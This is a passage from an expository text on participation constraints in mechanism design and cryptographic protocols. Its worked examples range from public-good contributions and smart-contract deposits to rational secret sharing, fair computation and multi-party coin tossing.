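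Saijo and Yamato (2009), in *Fundamental impossibility theorems on voluntary participation*, extended the result to people with different tastes and wealth. They studied Lindahl mechanisms, which charge each person their own price for the public good, chosen so that everyone wants the same amount. Suppose utility is money plus β ln y, where y is the amount of the public good, and everyone has more than β to spend. With n ≥ 2 identical members, each contributes β. A member who leaves saves β, but the public good shrinks from nβ to (n − 1)β, which lowers her utility by β ln(n/(n − 1)). This loss is at most about 0.69β, so she always gains by leaving. If the members differ, the one who contributes least always gains by leaving.

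For utilities like those of the towns, whether a member gains by leaving depends on the weight people put on private spending, which was 0.6 in the example. If all members are identical, one gains by leaving when this weight is above 0.5 in a group of two, above about 0.20 in a group of three and above about 0.03 in a group of ten. Saijo and Yamato take this as support for the economist Mancur Olson's conjecture that larger groups are less likely to provide public goods.

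Their 2001 paper compares joining with ratifying a treaty, and mentions President Bush's announcement that the United States would not ratify the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. Bush said the treaty would harm the American economy. A free-rider could give this reason, but so could a country that would be better off with no treaty at all than as a member.

### Two baselines

A participation constraint can compare joining with a world in which the scheme does not exist, or with one in which the scheme goes ahead without the person who refuses. In an ordinary auction, a bidder gets zero in both cases. With externalities, the choice of baseline can decide whether the constraint holds:

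| Payoff to one party | Weapon sale | Flood barrier |
|---|---|---|
| The scheme does not exist | 0 | 0 |
| I stay out while the other goes ahead | −10 | 6.93 |
| Both join | −10 | 6.73 |

The weapon sale meets the participation constraint only if the baseline is staying out while the others go ahead, whereas the flood barrier meets it only if the baseline is that the scheme does not exist.

Jehiel and colleagues' participation constraint compares taking part with staying out while the others go ahead. They set the no-trade payoff to zero only as a reference point for measuring gains and losses. Saijo and Yamato also use staying out while others go ahead as the baseline, and call the requirement the voluntary participation condition. They reserve "individual rationality" for the comparison with a world in which people have their original wealth and no public good. Voluntary participation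 is the stricter of the two requirements for public goods, since other people's contributions can only help an outsider, and the looser one for dangerous goods.

The baselines also correspond to different beliefs about how others will respond to a refusal. Saijo and Yamato call someone optimistic if they expect everyone else to join anyway, and pessimistic if they expect everyone else to refuse too. They leave open what happens when people expect something in between. When the good for sale is a weapon, the labels are reversed, because the best outcome for a country that refuses is that its rival refuses too.

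### Changing what a refuser gets

The organiser of a public project could promise to cancel it unless everyone joins. A town that refused would then get 0 instead of 6.93, so both towns would join. As Saijo and Yamato note, this works only if the organiser can stop the others from building the good themselves. A town left alone would be tempted to build its own barrier, since it would get 5.10 with one and 0 without.

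Some projects have this protection built in. Nishimura and Shinohara (2006) contrast Saijo and Yamato's result with earlier findings that efficient equilibria exist when the only choice is whether to provide the public good. Suppose a bridge costs 8 and is worth 5 to each of two towns. If one refuses to pay, the other won't build the bridge alone, so each is willing to contribute 4. But Saijo and Yamato cite work by Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson in which even very small transaction costs undermine the efficient outcome.

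People may also give up some of their own payoff to punish free-riders. In *Voluntary Participation and Spite in Public Good Provision Experiments*, Cason, Saijo and Yamato (1999) had American and Japanese subjects play in pairs. Each subject learned whether their partner had joined before choosing how much to contribute. Only the American results matched the equilibrium prediction. The Japanese subjects were more likely to act spitefully in the early rounds, although they never met the same partner twice, and they eventually contributed more efficiently than the Americans.

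The flood barrier example shows how spite could have this effect. Suppose a town left alone builds a barrier of size 2 instead of 4. Its own utility falls from 5.10 to 4.59, but the outsider's falls from 6.93 to 5.25. The outsider would then have done better by joining, which would have given it 6.73.

A seller of information can threaten buyers who refuse, much as the weapons seller does, but with less control. *Selling Information in Competitive Environments* (Bonatti, Dahleh and colleagues, 2022) considers an online platform that knows which product a customer wants and sells this information to competing merchants. The participation constraint compares a merchant's payoff from joining with the best it can get alone while the platform advises its rivals.

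Suppose there are two merchants and two equally likely products. In one version of the paper's model, a merchant gains 1 by offering the right product and loses 1 if its rival does. If both guess, each expects zero. If one refuses to buy the information and the platform tells the other the right product, the one that refused expects 1/2 − 1 = −1/2. Each merchant would therefore pay up to 1/2 for the information, even though when both have it, each gets zero before the payment, the same as when both guessed.

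A merchant that refuses the information still has a decision to make, unlike a country that refuses to buy a weapon, and can guess the right product half the time. The platform can't stop its customers from guessing too, and they will ignore its advice if it is right less often than their own best guess. This limits how far the platform can mislead one merchant to favour another.

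## A three-party deposit protocol: why doing nothing should be worth about zero

Someone who stays out of a deposit protocol usually neither gains nor loses, unlike a country that refused to bid for the weapon, which could still suffer from the sale. The outside option is then worth zero, so the participation constraint requires honest play to be worth at least zero. Protocol designers often prove only that honesty beats every deviation. Whether that proof also covers the participation constraint depends on the payoff from joining and then doing nothing.

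In this invented example, a client wants to analyse a large file and splits the work into three shares. Ana, Ben and Chloe each agree to do one share, which costs $10 in electricity and computer time. The client puts their wages into a smart contract, and each worker adds a $20 deposit. Whoever delivers a correct share by the deadline gets the deposit back and earns $12. Whoever delivers nothing gets the deposit back and earns nothing, and whoever delivers a wrong share loses the deposit. If any worker never pays the deposit, the contract cancels the job and refunds the others. We assume for now that the contract checks every share perfectly and charges no fees.

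### Staying out, being idle and dropping out

Chloe earns $2 if she does her share. If she stays out by never paying the deposit, she gets zero. If she pays the deposit but then does no work, she also gets zero, because the contract refunds her. If she drops out after doing half her share, she loses the $5 that the work cost her. In both of these last two cases, the contract receives a deposit and no result, so it has to treat them alike. It can treat staying out differently, because then it has no deposit.

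*Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (2017) describes a contract that treats staying out differently from joining and then doing nothing. A client pays two cloud companies to do the same computation and compares their answers. If either company misses the deadline for the deposit, the contract ends and refunds any money already paid in, so a company loses nothing by staying out. If both companies pay the deposit and then deliver nothing, the client keeps both deposits.

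*Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation* notes that "there is no way to force parties to participate in a protocol", so a party can always stay out. But a proof about deviations may leave out this option, because such proofs usually cover only what happens after everyone has joined.

### From equilibrium to participation

Suppose that no deviation gains more than a small amount ε over honest play. *What Can Cryptography Do For Decentralized Mechanism Design* (2022) defines ε-incentive compatibility in this way, for single players and for coalitions. For every deviation D, while everyone else is honest,

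u(honest) ≥ u(D) − ε.

Suppose also that idleness is one of the deviations and is worth at least −δ. Putting idleness in place of D gives

u(honest) ≥ u(idle) − ε ≥ −(ε + δ).

If ε and δ are both close to zero, honest play can't be worth much less than zero, so the equilibrium condition implies the participation constraint. In the example, both are exactly zero. If the client cut the wage to $8, Chloe would lose $2 by working honestly and would do better by being idle. Honest play would no longer be an equilibrium, and the designer would notice the problem.

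If the outside option is worth a nonzero amount w, doing nothing must be worth at least w − δ, and honest play is then worth at least w − (ε + δ).

For coalitions, the inequality applies only to the members' total, so a gain for Ana could offset a loss for Ben. But the inequality also applies to each party separately, as a coalition of one, which rules this out. A proof that covers only coalitions of one or two still bounds the total for all three parties, since the individual bounds add up to at least −3(ε + δ).

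The same reasoning applies to a result in *Coalition-Safe Equilibria with Virtual Payoffs* (Kiayias and Stouka, 2020). The paper studies blockchains on which participants pay for every attempt to produce a block and earn a reward when an attempt succeeds. A coalition may make fewer attempts than the protocol prescribes, and if it makes none, it pays nothing and earns nothing. When utility is rewards minus costs, doing nothing is therefore worth exactly zero, and honest play can be an equilibrium only if honest participants at least roughly break even.

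### When idleness costs more than honesty

Now suppose the client cuts the wage to $8 and the contract keeps $5 from anyone who delivers nothing.

| Chloe's choice | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Join and do the work | 8 − 10 = −$2 |
| Join and be idle | −$5 |
| Stay out | $0 |

Once Chloe has joined, the fine makes working her best choice, and the same is true for Ana and Ben. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, but all three would rather stay out because the wage is too low. The derivation still holds with δ = 5, but it guarantees only that honest play loses no more than $5.

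A published definition allows a similar case. *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing* (Schwartzbach, 2021) uses deposits to help strangers trade online. In one example, a seller offers an item for $100 that is worth $50 to him, and a judge who errs 10% of the time settles any dispute. The buyer deposits $225 and the seller about $56. An honest seller gains $50, while one who pays the deposit and sends nothing expects to lose $50. The paper's definition of security requires that any party who deviates end up worse off by at least a chosen amount, here $100, than if they had played honestly.

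If the item were worth $120 to the seller, the same formulas show that the seller would lose $20 by being honest and an expected $120 by sending nothing. The gap would still be $100 and the definition would still hold, although no sensible seller would agree to the sale. Schwartzbach avoids this case by assuming that the price lies between the item's value to the seller and its value to the buyer, so the participation constraint is part of that assumption, not of the definition of security.

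*Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* also assumes that the participation constraint holds. To stop the two companies from agreeing on a wrong answer, the deposit must exceed the cost of the computation plus the fee for settling a dispute. This condition doesn't include the wage, so a large enough deposit would deter collusion even if the job paid too little. The paper separately assumes that the wage at least covers the cost of the work, because "the clouds do not accept under-paid jobs".

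Designers still have a good reason to punish idleness. Suppose the client pays each party $12 only if all three shares arrive. If Chloe is idle, Ana and Ben each lose the $10 they spent on their shares. The contract could cover their costs by splitting Chloe's $20 deposit between them. But idleness would then be worth −$20, and meeting the equilibrium condition would be almost no evidence that joining was worthwhile. The designer would have to compare the wage with the cost of the work directly.

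### When idleness pays

The opposite mistake is to pay people for joining. Suppose the client goes back to paying $12 per share, with no fine for idleness, but worries that too few people will sign up. The contract now accepts anyone, divides the file among all who register, and pays an extra $1 for each deposit. Chloe's computer can finish only one share before the deadline, but she can register under as many names as she likes.

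| Chloe's choice | Shares delivered | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One name, honest | 1 | 12 − 10 + 1 = $3 |
| One name, idle | 0 | $1 |
| 100 names, all idle | 0 | $100 |
| 100 names, one of them honest | 1 | $102 |

If Chloe joins under one name, her best choice is to work, but under 100 names she can collect $100 without working. She has to lock up $2,000 in deposits, but the contract returns them. Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one person poses as many participants.

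A smaller bonus would not solve the problem. If each idle name earns a and costs κ to create, then k names earn a net k(a − κ). This grows without limit in k if a > κ, so even a one-cent bonus is worth collecting when names are free. A gain that is negligible in the cryptographic sense is harmless, because an attacker with limited computing power can create only polynomially many names, and a negligible amount multiplied by a polynomial is still negligible.

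Adding up the utilities of a coalition's members deals with part of this problem. Biçer, Yıldız and Küpçü (2023), in *m-Stability*, point out that the sum is also the right measure when one party joins under several identities. If Chloe secretly controlled two of the three original places, an equilibrium condition for coalitions of two would cover her. But the condition only compares what a fixed list of participants would earn by deviating and by being honest. It doesn't cover whether someone would gain by adding names to the list.

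The designer can close this gap by ensuring that an idle name never earns more than it costs to create. Together with the derivation, this bounds the value of idling from above and below. An equilibrium that nobody wants to join can exist if idling is worth far less than zero, and false names can drain the contract if it is worth more than zero.

### Better than honest play, or better than zero?

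Whether an attack looks profitable depends on what the analyst compares it with. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (2026) studies groups that jointly control a decryption key and might sell its use to an outsider. It compares the coalition's payoff from selling with its payoff from honest play, and treats the coalition as a single player because the members can pay each other. Other analyses test only whether the attack earns more than zero.

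The two tests disagree only when the attack's payoff lies between zero and the payoff from honesty. Some possible payoffs for Chloe show how each test can mislead:

| Honest play | Attack | Better than honest play? | Better than zero? | Chloe's best choice before joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $5 | Yes | Yes | Attack |
| $2 | $1 | No | Yes | Be honest |
| −$2 | −$1 | Yes | No | Stay out |

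In the middle row, the comparison with zero gives a false alarm, because Chloe would earn $1 less by attacking than by playing honestly. The comparison with honest play gives a false alarm in the last row, where Chloe would never join.

Chloe will join and attack only if attacking is worth more to her than playing honestly and more than staying out, which is worth zero. If the participation constraint holds, honest play is worth at least zero, so it is enough to compare attacking with honest play. If the constraint fails, staying out is better than honest play, so attacking should be compared with zero.

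The answer can change once Chloe has paid her deposit. Suppose the contract keeps $5 from anyone who delivers nothing. Chloe signs up expecting to earn $2, but then electricity prices rise and she expects to lose $2 instead. She can no longer stay out, and being idle would cost her $5, so an attack that loses only $1 is her best choice. A designer who tested only for attacks that earn more than zero would miss this one.

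It also matters which choice has a payoff of zero. In the deposit example, Chloe gets zero by staying away from the job altogether. *TEE-BFT* (2025) models computing providers who might collude to steal a prize. A provider who joins the plot expects a share of the prize minus an expected sanction, while one who doesn't join gets zero. Not joining seems to mean carrying on as usual, since the model leaves ordinary earnings out of both payoffs. If so, "better than zero" in this model means "better than honest play".

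### Why the value is only roughly zero

Even in a well-designed protocol, doing nothing is rarely worth exactly zero. An idle party might guess a secret key and win a prize without working, but the expected gain is negligible. With a 128-bit key and a $1 million prize, one guess is worth only about $3 × 10⁻³³.

Transaction fees don't shrink when keys get longer. Suppose Chloe pays 25 cents to make her deposit and 25 cents to withdraw it. Being idle now costs her 50 cents, and honest work earns $1.50 instead of $2. Both payoffs fall by the same amount, so the fees don't affect her choice between working and being idle, but they make joining less attractive. Fees can also affect the choice between honesty and an attack if the two require different transactions. *Rapidash*, by Chung, Masserova and colleagues, allows for this with a slack proportional to the fee.

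The deposit has a cost too, because Chloe can't use the money while the contract holds it. At an interest rate of 5% a year, locking up $20 for 30 days costs about 8 cents. Together with the fees, this makes idleness worth about −$0.58, so the derivation guarantees only that an honest player loses no more than 58 cents. Chloe would bear the same cost for each of her 100 idle names. With a $1 bonus per name she would still earn about $42 in total, but a 50-cent bonus would be less than the cost.

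With a deposit of $500, the lost interest alone would be about $2.05, and honest work would no longer pay. This limits how far a designer can raise deposits to deter attacks. Schwartzbach proves that if a scheme never pays out more than it takes in, its largest punishment must grow at least in proportion to the loss it imposes on deviators. A stronger deterrent therefore requires more locked money, which makes the participation constraint harder to satisfy.

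*Cryptographic and Financial Fairness* (Friolo, Massacci and colleagues, 2022) includes this cost in its definition of fairness. It calculates each party's net cost of taking part, discounting payments according to when they occur, and defines a protocol as financially fair if that net cost is the same for all honest parties. This definition rules out protocols that make one party lock up money much longer than another without compensation, but a net cost that is equal for everyone can still be too high.

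### How published definitions state the requirement

Amoussou-Guenou, Herlihy and colleagues (2025), in *The Smart Contract Model*, set out separate conditions for protocols that exchange assets across blockchains:

- **Coalition Nash equilibrium:** no coalition can increase its total utility by deviating while the others comply.
- **Liveness:** if everyone complies, the agreed transfers take place and every party ends up with positive utility.
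- **Safety:** no party that complies ends up worse off, even if others deviate.

Liveness includes a strict version of the participation constraint, because it requires each party to gain by taking part. Safety adds protection against misconduct by other parties, which neither the equilibrium condition nor liveness covers. The paper's formula for safety requires utility above zero, but its worked example proves only that utility is never negative. The weaker version fits the paper's wording, because an honest party whose exchange fails gets exactly zero.

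Variations on the deposit example show how each condition can fail while at least one other holds. If the contract pays $12 for any answer without checking it, honest work still earns $2 and nobody can hurt an honest party, but the equilibrium fails because a made-up answer earns $12. If the wage is $8, and the contract compensates parties when others are idle but heavily fines them for their own idleness, honesty can be an equilibrium, but liveness and safety both fail because an honest party loses $2. If the client pays only for a complete set of shares and gives no compensation, the equilibrium and liveness hold, but safety fails because Ana loses $10 when Chloe is idle.

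 A wage of exactly $10 separates liveness from safety: honest work then earns zero, so nobody loses by complying, but nobody gains either.

Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues also require that the outcome in which no assets change hands be worth at least zero to everyone, because a deviating party can always block progress. If this is the outcome when a coalition does nothing, then doing nothing is worth at least zero to the coalition, and the coalition condition already implies that honest play is too. Liveness then adds only that the gain must be positive. The paper leaves out transaction fees and the time parties waste on failed exchanges.

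In an appendix on game theory, Kiayias and Stouka list the participation constraint by name beside incentive compatibility, and explain that it requires that taking part "does not result in lower utility compared to not participating". Their definition of equilibrium does not include it as a separate condition, and compares a deviating coalition only with an honest one.

In *Fair Computation with Rational Players*, Groce and Katz show a problem that can arise when a model omits this requirement. Asharov, Canetti and Hazay had described a case in which no protocol could give two self-interested parties a fair computation that was correct more than half the time. Each party holds a random bit, and both want to know whether the bits differ. A party gets 1 if it alone answers correctly, −1 if only the other does, and 0 otherwise. If both run a perfect protocol, both are right and each gets 0.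 If both guess, each expects ¼ × 1 + ¼ × (−1) + ½ × 0, which is also 0. Groce and Katz observe that the parties therefore had "no incentive to run a protocol at all".

If both parties instead get ½ when both are right, honest play is worth ½, while refusing to take part and guessing is worth only ⅛. Groce and Katz prove that a fair protocol exists whenever both parties would strictly prefer to let a trusted third party do the computation honestly, as they would here. They call this condition "incentive compatible", but when the only alternative is to abort, it is a participation constraint with a strict inequality.

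In Biçer and colleagues' main example, a client pays several contractors to run the same program, and some may save money by running a cheaper one that is often wrong. They remark that the reward must exceed the cost of honest work "for this mechanism to be meaningful". They also use this requirement in their equilibrium proof to limit how much a lazy contractor can save.

*CoBRA* (2025) requires only that no rational validator, a participant who approves a blockchain's transactions, can profit from helping to break the system's safety or liveness guarantees, even by colluding with malicious validators. It does not require honesty to be the most profitable strategy, because a validator who accepts a bribe to delay a transaction can earn more than one who includes it at once. This condition alone therefore does not imply that honest play is worth as much as doing nothing, so the derivation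 cannot start from it.

Safety conditions also vary. *Fairness in the Wild* (Chung, Masserova and colleagues, 2025) protects honest participants against opponents who may receive bribes or other outside rewards up to a fixed limit. An opponent with a large enough outside reward may be willing to lose money inside the protocol, so a proof that deviations don't pay there is not enough to keep honest participants safe.

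## Rebuilding a shared secret: when silence pays

In a well-designed deposit protocol, a party that joins and then does nothing gets about zero. But when the reward is information, doing nothing can be worth more than honest play, because a silent party still receives what the others send.

Secret sharing divides a secret, such as the key to a vault, among several people so that any t of them can rebuild it and any smaller group learns nothing about it. Adi Shamir's 1979 scheme hides the secret in a polynomial, which for t = 2 is a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7 and all arithmetic is modulo 11, so numbers wrap around from 10 to 0. A dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and uses the line 7 + 3x. Ana gets its height at x = 1, which is 10, and Ben gets its height at x = 2, which is 13 − 11 = 2. Together they can find the line and read off its height at x = 0, which is 7. Ana learns nothing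 about the secret from her number alone, because every possible secret fits it with some slope.

Joseph Halpern and Vanessa Teague asked in 2004 what happens if the holders of the shares are selfish. Each wants above all to learn the secret, and after that wants as few others as possible to learn it. *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* (2019) gives the example of heirs who hold shares of the location of a pot of gold. Suppose learning the secret alone is worth 3 to Ana, learning it together with Ben is worth 2, and nobody learning it is worth 0. If only Ben learns it, she gets −1. They send their shares at the same moment or stay silent, and the dealer has signed the shares so that nobody can send a false one. Ana's payoff is then:

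| | Ben sends | Ben is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Ana sends | 2 | −1 |
| Ana is silent | 3 | 0 |

Ana gains 1 by staying silent whatever Ben does. The same is true for Ben, so neither sends anything and both get 0.

The participation constraint holds here, since an honest exchange is worth 2 and staying out is worth 0. But honest exchange is not an equilibrium, because a party that stays silent gets 3. Gordon and Katz (2006), in *Rational Secret Sharing, Revisited*, build the participation constraint into the utility function. They assume that every player prefers any outcome in which he learns the secret to any in which he doesn't, so he always prefers a successful exchange to no exchange.

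Spare shares weaken the incentive to stay silent but don't remove it. Suppose Chloe also has a share and any two of the three shares reveal the secret. If everyone sends, no single party can gain by staying silent, because the other two shares already reveal the secret. But silence never hurts Chloe, and if only one of the others sends, her silence keeps the sender from learning the secret. Silence therefore weakly dominates sending, and Gordon and Katz expect such players to end up sending nothing. Ben and Chloe can also gain immediately as a coalition, because if both stay silent while Ana sends, they learn the secret and she doesn't.

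### Why a known last round unravels cooperation

The holders could exchange information over ten rounds and agree to stop if anyone falls silent. In round ten, this threat deters nobody because no rounds remain, so nobody sends. Everyone can predict this, so silence in round nine carries no penalty either, and the same reasoning leads back to round one. Halpern and Teague used this argument, known as backward induction, to rule out every protocol with a fixed number of rounds. They found that cooperation is possible if chance decides when the protocol ends.

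Gordon and Katz's version of the remedy is simpler and works as follows:

1. With probability β, the dealer hands out fresh shares of the real secret. Otherwise the dealer hands out shares of a fake, a value that everyone knows can't be the secret.
2. All the holders send their shares at the same moment.
3. If the rebuilt value is a possible secret, it is the real one and they stop. If it is a fake, they go back to step 1.
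4. If anyone's share is missing, the others never send again.

Ana can't tell from her own share whether the round is real. If she stays silent, she learns the secret alone with probability β and gets 3. Otherwise she learns only a fake, Ben stops sending, and she gets 0. Honesty is worth 2, so silence doesn't pay as long as 3β < 2. At β = 0.6, silence is worth 1.8 and the exchange takes about 1.7 rounds on average. For other payoffs, the condition is

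U(all learn) > β × U(only I learn) + (1 − β) × U(nobody learns).

Staying silent is still worth 3β, which is more than staying out is worth. In the deposit example, participants had a reason to create false names because even an idle name had positive value, but here the dealer decides who receives a share.

The more valuable it is to learn the secret alone, the longer the exchange takes. If learning it alone is worth 100, β must be below 0.02, which means more than 50 rounds on average. If each round also lowers every participant's payoff by 0.01, then with β = 0.01 honest players expect 100 rounds and a net payoff of 1, while staying silent yields 0.99. If each round lowers the payoff by 0.02, no value of β works, because reducing β to make silence less rewarding also lengthens the exchange and lowers the payoff from honesty too much.

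Halpern and Teague's original solution for three players relies on a similar uncertainty. Each player secretly flips a biased coin, and a joint computation reveals only whether the number of heads is odd. If the number is odd, everyone with heads sends their share. A player with heads doesn't know whether the other two also have heads and will send their shares, or whether she is the only one sending. Halpern and Teague thought no solution existed for two players. Gordon and Katz traced this mistake to an unstated assumption that the dealer always hands out shares of the real secret. They also showed that after the first distribution the players can replace the dealer with a joint computation.

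Both solutions require everyone to send at the same moment. If messages can arrive one after another, each player will wait to see the others' shares, and nobody will send. Fuchsbauer, Katz and Naccache later designed protocols that do not need simultaneous messages (*Efficient Rational Secret Sharing in Standard Communication Networks*, 2010).

Cryptography can also bring back a last round. Kol and Naor (2008), in *Cryptography and Game Theory*, point out that the earlier cryptographic solutions effectively have an exponential upper limit on their running time, so backward induction applies to them. This problem doesn't show up under a definition that ignores negligible gains, because honest players almost never reach so late a round. Kol and Naor's stricter standard, as Katz explains in *Bridging Game Theory and Cryptography*, requires honesty to remain the best choice at every point that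 honest play could reach, however unlikely.

### Coalitions and unpredictable players

Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, extended the solution to coalitions. They call a protocol k-resilient if, for every coalition of at most k parties and everything it might do,

uᵢ(coalition deviates) ≤ uᵢ(everyone honest) for every member i.

k-resilience is stricter than a coalition-resistant equilibrium, which requires only that no coalition can raise its members' total payoff by deviating. If a deviation earns Ana $10 and costs Ben $15, their total falls, but k-resilience still rules it out because Ana gains. Abraham and colleagues have in mind cases where one member controls the others, for example by hijacking their computers, and doesn't care what the others lose.

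A k-resilient protocol gives an honest party only indirect protection. It removes the coalition's motive to deviate, but doesn't limit the harm if the coalition deviates anyway. Abraham and colleagues therefore define a second property, t-immunity, which concerns everyone outside the deviating group. For every group of at most t parties and everything it might do,

uⱼ(group deviates) ≥ uⱼ(everyone honest) for every j outside the group.

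If joining and playing honestly is worthwhile when everyone is honest, t-immunity ensures that it stays worthwhile whatever t of the others do, and whatever their motives. Motives are hard to predict. Abraham and colleagues mention the file-sharing network Gnutella, where selfish users had no apparent reason to share files and almost 70% of users shared none. Yet the top 1% of sharing hosts supplied nearly half of all responses.

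Gordon and Katz's two-party protocol is 1-resilient but not 1-immune. Suppose β = 0.6 and Ben stays silent in the first round out of spite. Ana gets −1 if the round is real and 0 if it is fake, so her expected payoff is −0.6. She would do better to stay out, even though the protocol is an equilibrium and is worth 2 to her when both parties are honest.

Spare shares can add protection when the number of rounds is random and no holder knows which round is last. Suppose there are seven holders, any three can rebuild the secret, and two collude. The other five can recover it even if the colluders send false shares, because error-correcting codes can find the right polynomial. Abraham and colleagues show that a single protocol then works for any numerical payoffs, as long as no holder would rather not learn the secret. The same is possible whenever fewer than a third of the holders collude. If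 every share is needed, a protocol can still withstand coalitions of all but one holder, but the designer must know enough about the payoffs to choose β. Gilad Asharov and Yehuda Lindell showed in *Utility Dependence in Correct and Fair Rational Secret Sharing* that this knowledge is essential when there are only two parties.

### Computing a joint answer

Rebuilding a secret is a special case of joint computation, in which parties hold private inputs and want to know the value of a function of all those inputs. For example, two millionaires might want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that no protocol can in general guarantee that both parties get the answer if one may quit early.

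Asharov, Canetti and Hazay (2011), in *Towards a Game Theoretic View of Secure Computation*, express the standard security requirements as games between two parties who can quit but can't otherwise cheat. Two of these games, for correctness and privacy, include a participation constraint. In the correctness game, a party gets 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 1 for never taking part. A protocol that gives a wrong answer 10% of the time is worth 0.9, so both parties would rather stay out. In the privacy game, a party loses 1 if the other correctly guesses which of two equally likely inputs it holds. The other party can guess right half the time without any protocol, so staying out is worth −½. Joining is no worse only if the protocol does not noticeably improve that guess.

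Their fairness game uses the payoffs of the random-bit example from the previous section, in which being right together is worth no more than being wrong together. Asharov and colleagues prove that a protocol is fair in this sense only if each party's chance of predicting the answer grows by no more than a negligible amount per round. A party with two equally likely answers starts at 50%, and a polynomial number of negligible steps adds almost nothing, so no fair protocol can be right noticeably more than half the time. Fair protocols can reach 50%, for example by giving both parties the right answer half the time and both a wrong one otherwise.

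Groce and Katz traced this failure to payoffs that make guessing as good as taking part. In their repaired example, Ana and Ben earn ½ each when both are right about whether their bits differ. In the ideal world of their theorem, a trusted third party gives both the answer, and if either refuses to take part, both must guess from their own input. For every input a party might hold, taking part must be strictly better than refusing, so the participation constraint applies at the interim stage. A party's outside option is its payoff from guessing. That payoff also depends on how the other party would guess, much as a country's outside option in the weapon sale depended on who else would get the weapon.

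The protocol that replaces the third party has a hidden round, as in secret sharing. A secure computation first prepares a list of answers for each party. Answers before the hidden round, which is chosen at random, are fakes drawn from the same distribution as the party's guesses, and from that round on they are all correct. The computation splits each answer into two pieces and gives one to each party. In every round Ben sends Ana the piece she is missing, and then she sends him his. If one of them quits, the other uses the last answer received.

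Ben can't gain by quitting, because Ana always learns her answer first. Ana may be tempted to quit once she has the real answer, but she can't recognise it. Let a be her payoff when both are right, b her payoff when only she is right, and w the most she can expect from refusing and guessing. If the current round is the first real one with probability α, quitting earns her at most αb + (1 − α)w. This is less than a whenever

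α < (a − w) / (b − w).

In the repaired example a = ½, b = 1 and w = ⅛, so α must be below 3/7. Suppose each round has a 20% chance of being the first real one if no earlier round was real. Quitting is then worth at most 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × ⅛ = 0.3, compared with ½ for continuing. With Asharov and colleagues' payoffs, a and w are both zero, so α would have to be negative. A protocol can deter quitting only if taking part is worth more than guessing, because otherwise any chance that the round is real makes quitting the better choice.

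This protocol has a known last round, and a participant would gain by quitting there if the real answer had not arrived earlier. With 128 rounds, the chance that it had not is about 5 in 10 trillion. Groce and Katz ignore negligible gains, so backward induction does not rule out their equilibrium.

In an earlier version of their paper, Groce and Katz required both parties to gain strictly from the ideal computation. In the version published in 2012, they note that it is enough for one party to do so. That party can take Ana's role, since only the party who learns first is tempted to quit. The other party may be indifferent between taking part and guessing, but then it would stay out if running the protocol lowered its utility even slightly.

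### Taking part and telling the truth

A party can also take part and lie about its input. If Ana reports the opposite of her bit, the third party's answer will be wrong. She can correct it by flipping it but Ben can't, so she earns 1 instead of ½. The repaired example therefore meets the participation constraint but not incentive compatibility. A second theorem by Groce and Katz covers parties who may behave in any way they like, and it requires that no party gain by refusing or lying in the ideal world.

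Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz had already studied which functions selfish parties can compute with the help of a trusted centre, a subject they called non-cooperative computation. In *Towards a General Theory of Non-Cooperative Computation*, McGrew, Porter and Shoham restate the main theorem for independent yes-or-no inputs. If everyone cares first about being right and second about being the only one who is right, honest reporting is an equilibrium exactly when the function is neither reversible nor dominated.

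A function is reversible if some party can always work out the true answer after lying, as Ana can with her bit. This makes incentive compatibility fail. A function is dominated if some party has an input that settles the answer alone. Suppose the question is whether Ana and Ben both want to merge their firms, and Ana doesn't. She already knows that the answer is no, so she needs nothing from the centre and can mislead Ben by saying yes. In Groce and Katz's ideal world, she would also do at least as well by refusing to take part, so domination makes the strict participation constraint fail.

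A majority vote among three people has neither problem. Suppose Ana favours a plan but votes against it, and the centre announces that the plan has lost. If both others voted no, the announcement matches the true majority. If they were split, her honest vote would have changed the result. She can't tell which happened, so if she lies, she may not learn the right answer.

Whether people follow the protocol depends on how they rank their goals. McGrew and colleagues prove that if everyone cares more about keeping others ignorant than about being right, honest reporting is not an equilibrium for any function. Gordon and Katz rule out such preferences by assuming that people care most about learning the secret. Without that assumption, the threat to stop sending would not deter deviation.

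Katz thinks it is a mistake to consider only functions for which honest reporting is an equilibrium. He suggests starting with any equilibrium of the ideal world, including one in which parties change their inputs, and asking whether a real protocol can reproduce it. But refusal counts as a possible input. If either party refuses, the other gets no answer whatever it does, so mutual refusal can also be an equilibrium. The definition therefore does not guarantee that anyone wants to take part.

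### Tossing a coin when quitters forfeit

A participant no longer gains by staying silent if the protocol can award the prize to someone else. Suppose Ana and Ben toss a coin over the internet. Ana first commits to a random bit, as if sealing it in an envelope. Ben announces a random bit, Ana opens her envelope, and Ben wins if the two bits differ. Ana learns the result first, so she could refuse to open her envelope if she has lost. Cleve proved that two-party protocols cannot prevent a quitter from influencing the toss. Manuel Blum, who introduced the problem, asked only that nobody be able to influence it in their own favour. If a player who quits forfeits the toss, Ana has no reason to quit.

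*Game Theoretic Notions of Fairness in Multi-Party Coin Toss* (Chung, Guo and colleagues, 2018) extends this idea to larger groups. Each player bets one unit of the cryptocurrency Ether on 0 or 1. Winners gain one Ether and losers lose their stake. A player's average gain from an honest toss is zero, so the participation constraint is only just met, and any entry fee would violate it.

Suppose Ana bets on 0, and Ben and Chloe bet on 1. All three commit to random bits, then Ana opens hers, and finally Ben and Chloe open theirs. If Ben or Chloe refuses, the outcome is 0. Otherwise it is 0 if the number of ones is even and 1 if it is odd. The payoffs are:

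| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Ana and Ben together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

This protocol is a coalition-resistant equilibrium because Ana opens her bit before she has seen the others, Ben and Chloe can only lose by refusing to open theirs, and the total for Ana and Ben is the same whatever happens. Yet Ben can force a 0 by refusing to open his bit, and Chloe then loses her stake, so the protocol is not even 1-immune. It isn't 2-resilient either, since Ana's payoff rises from an average of 0 to 1 if Ben helps her.

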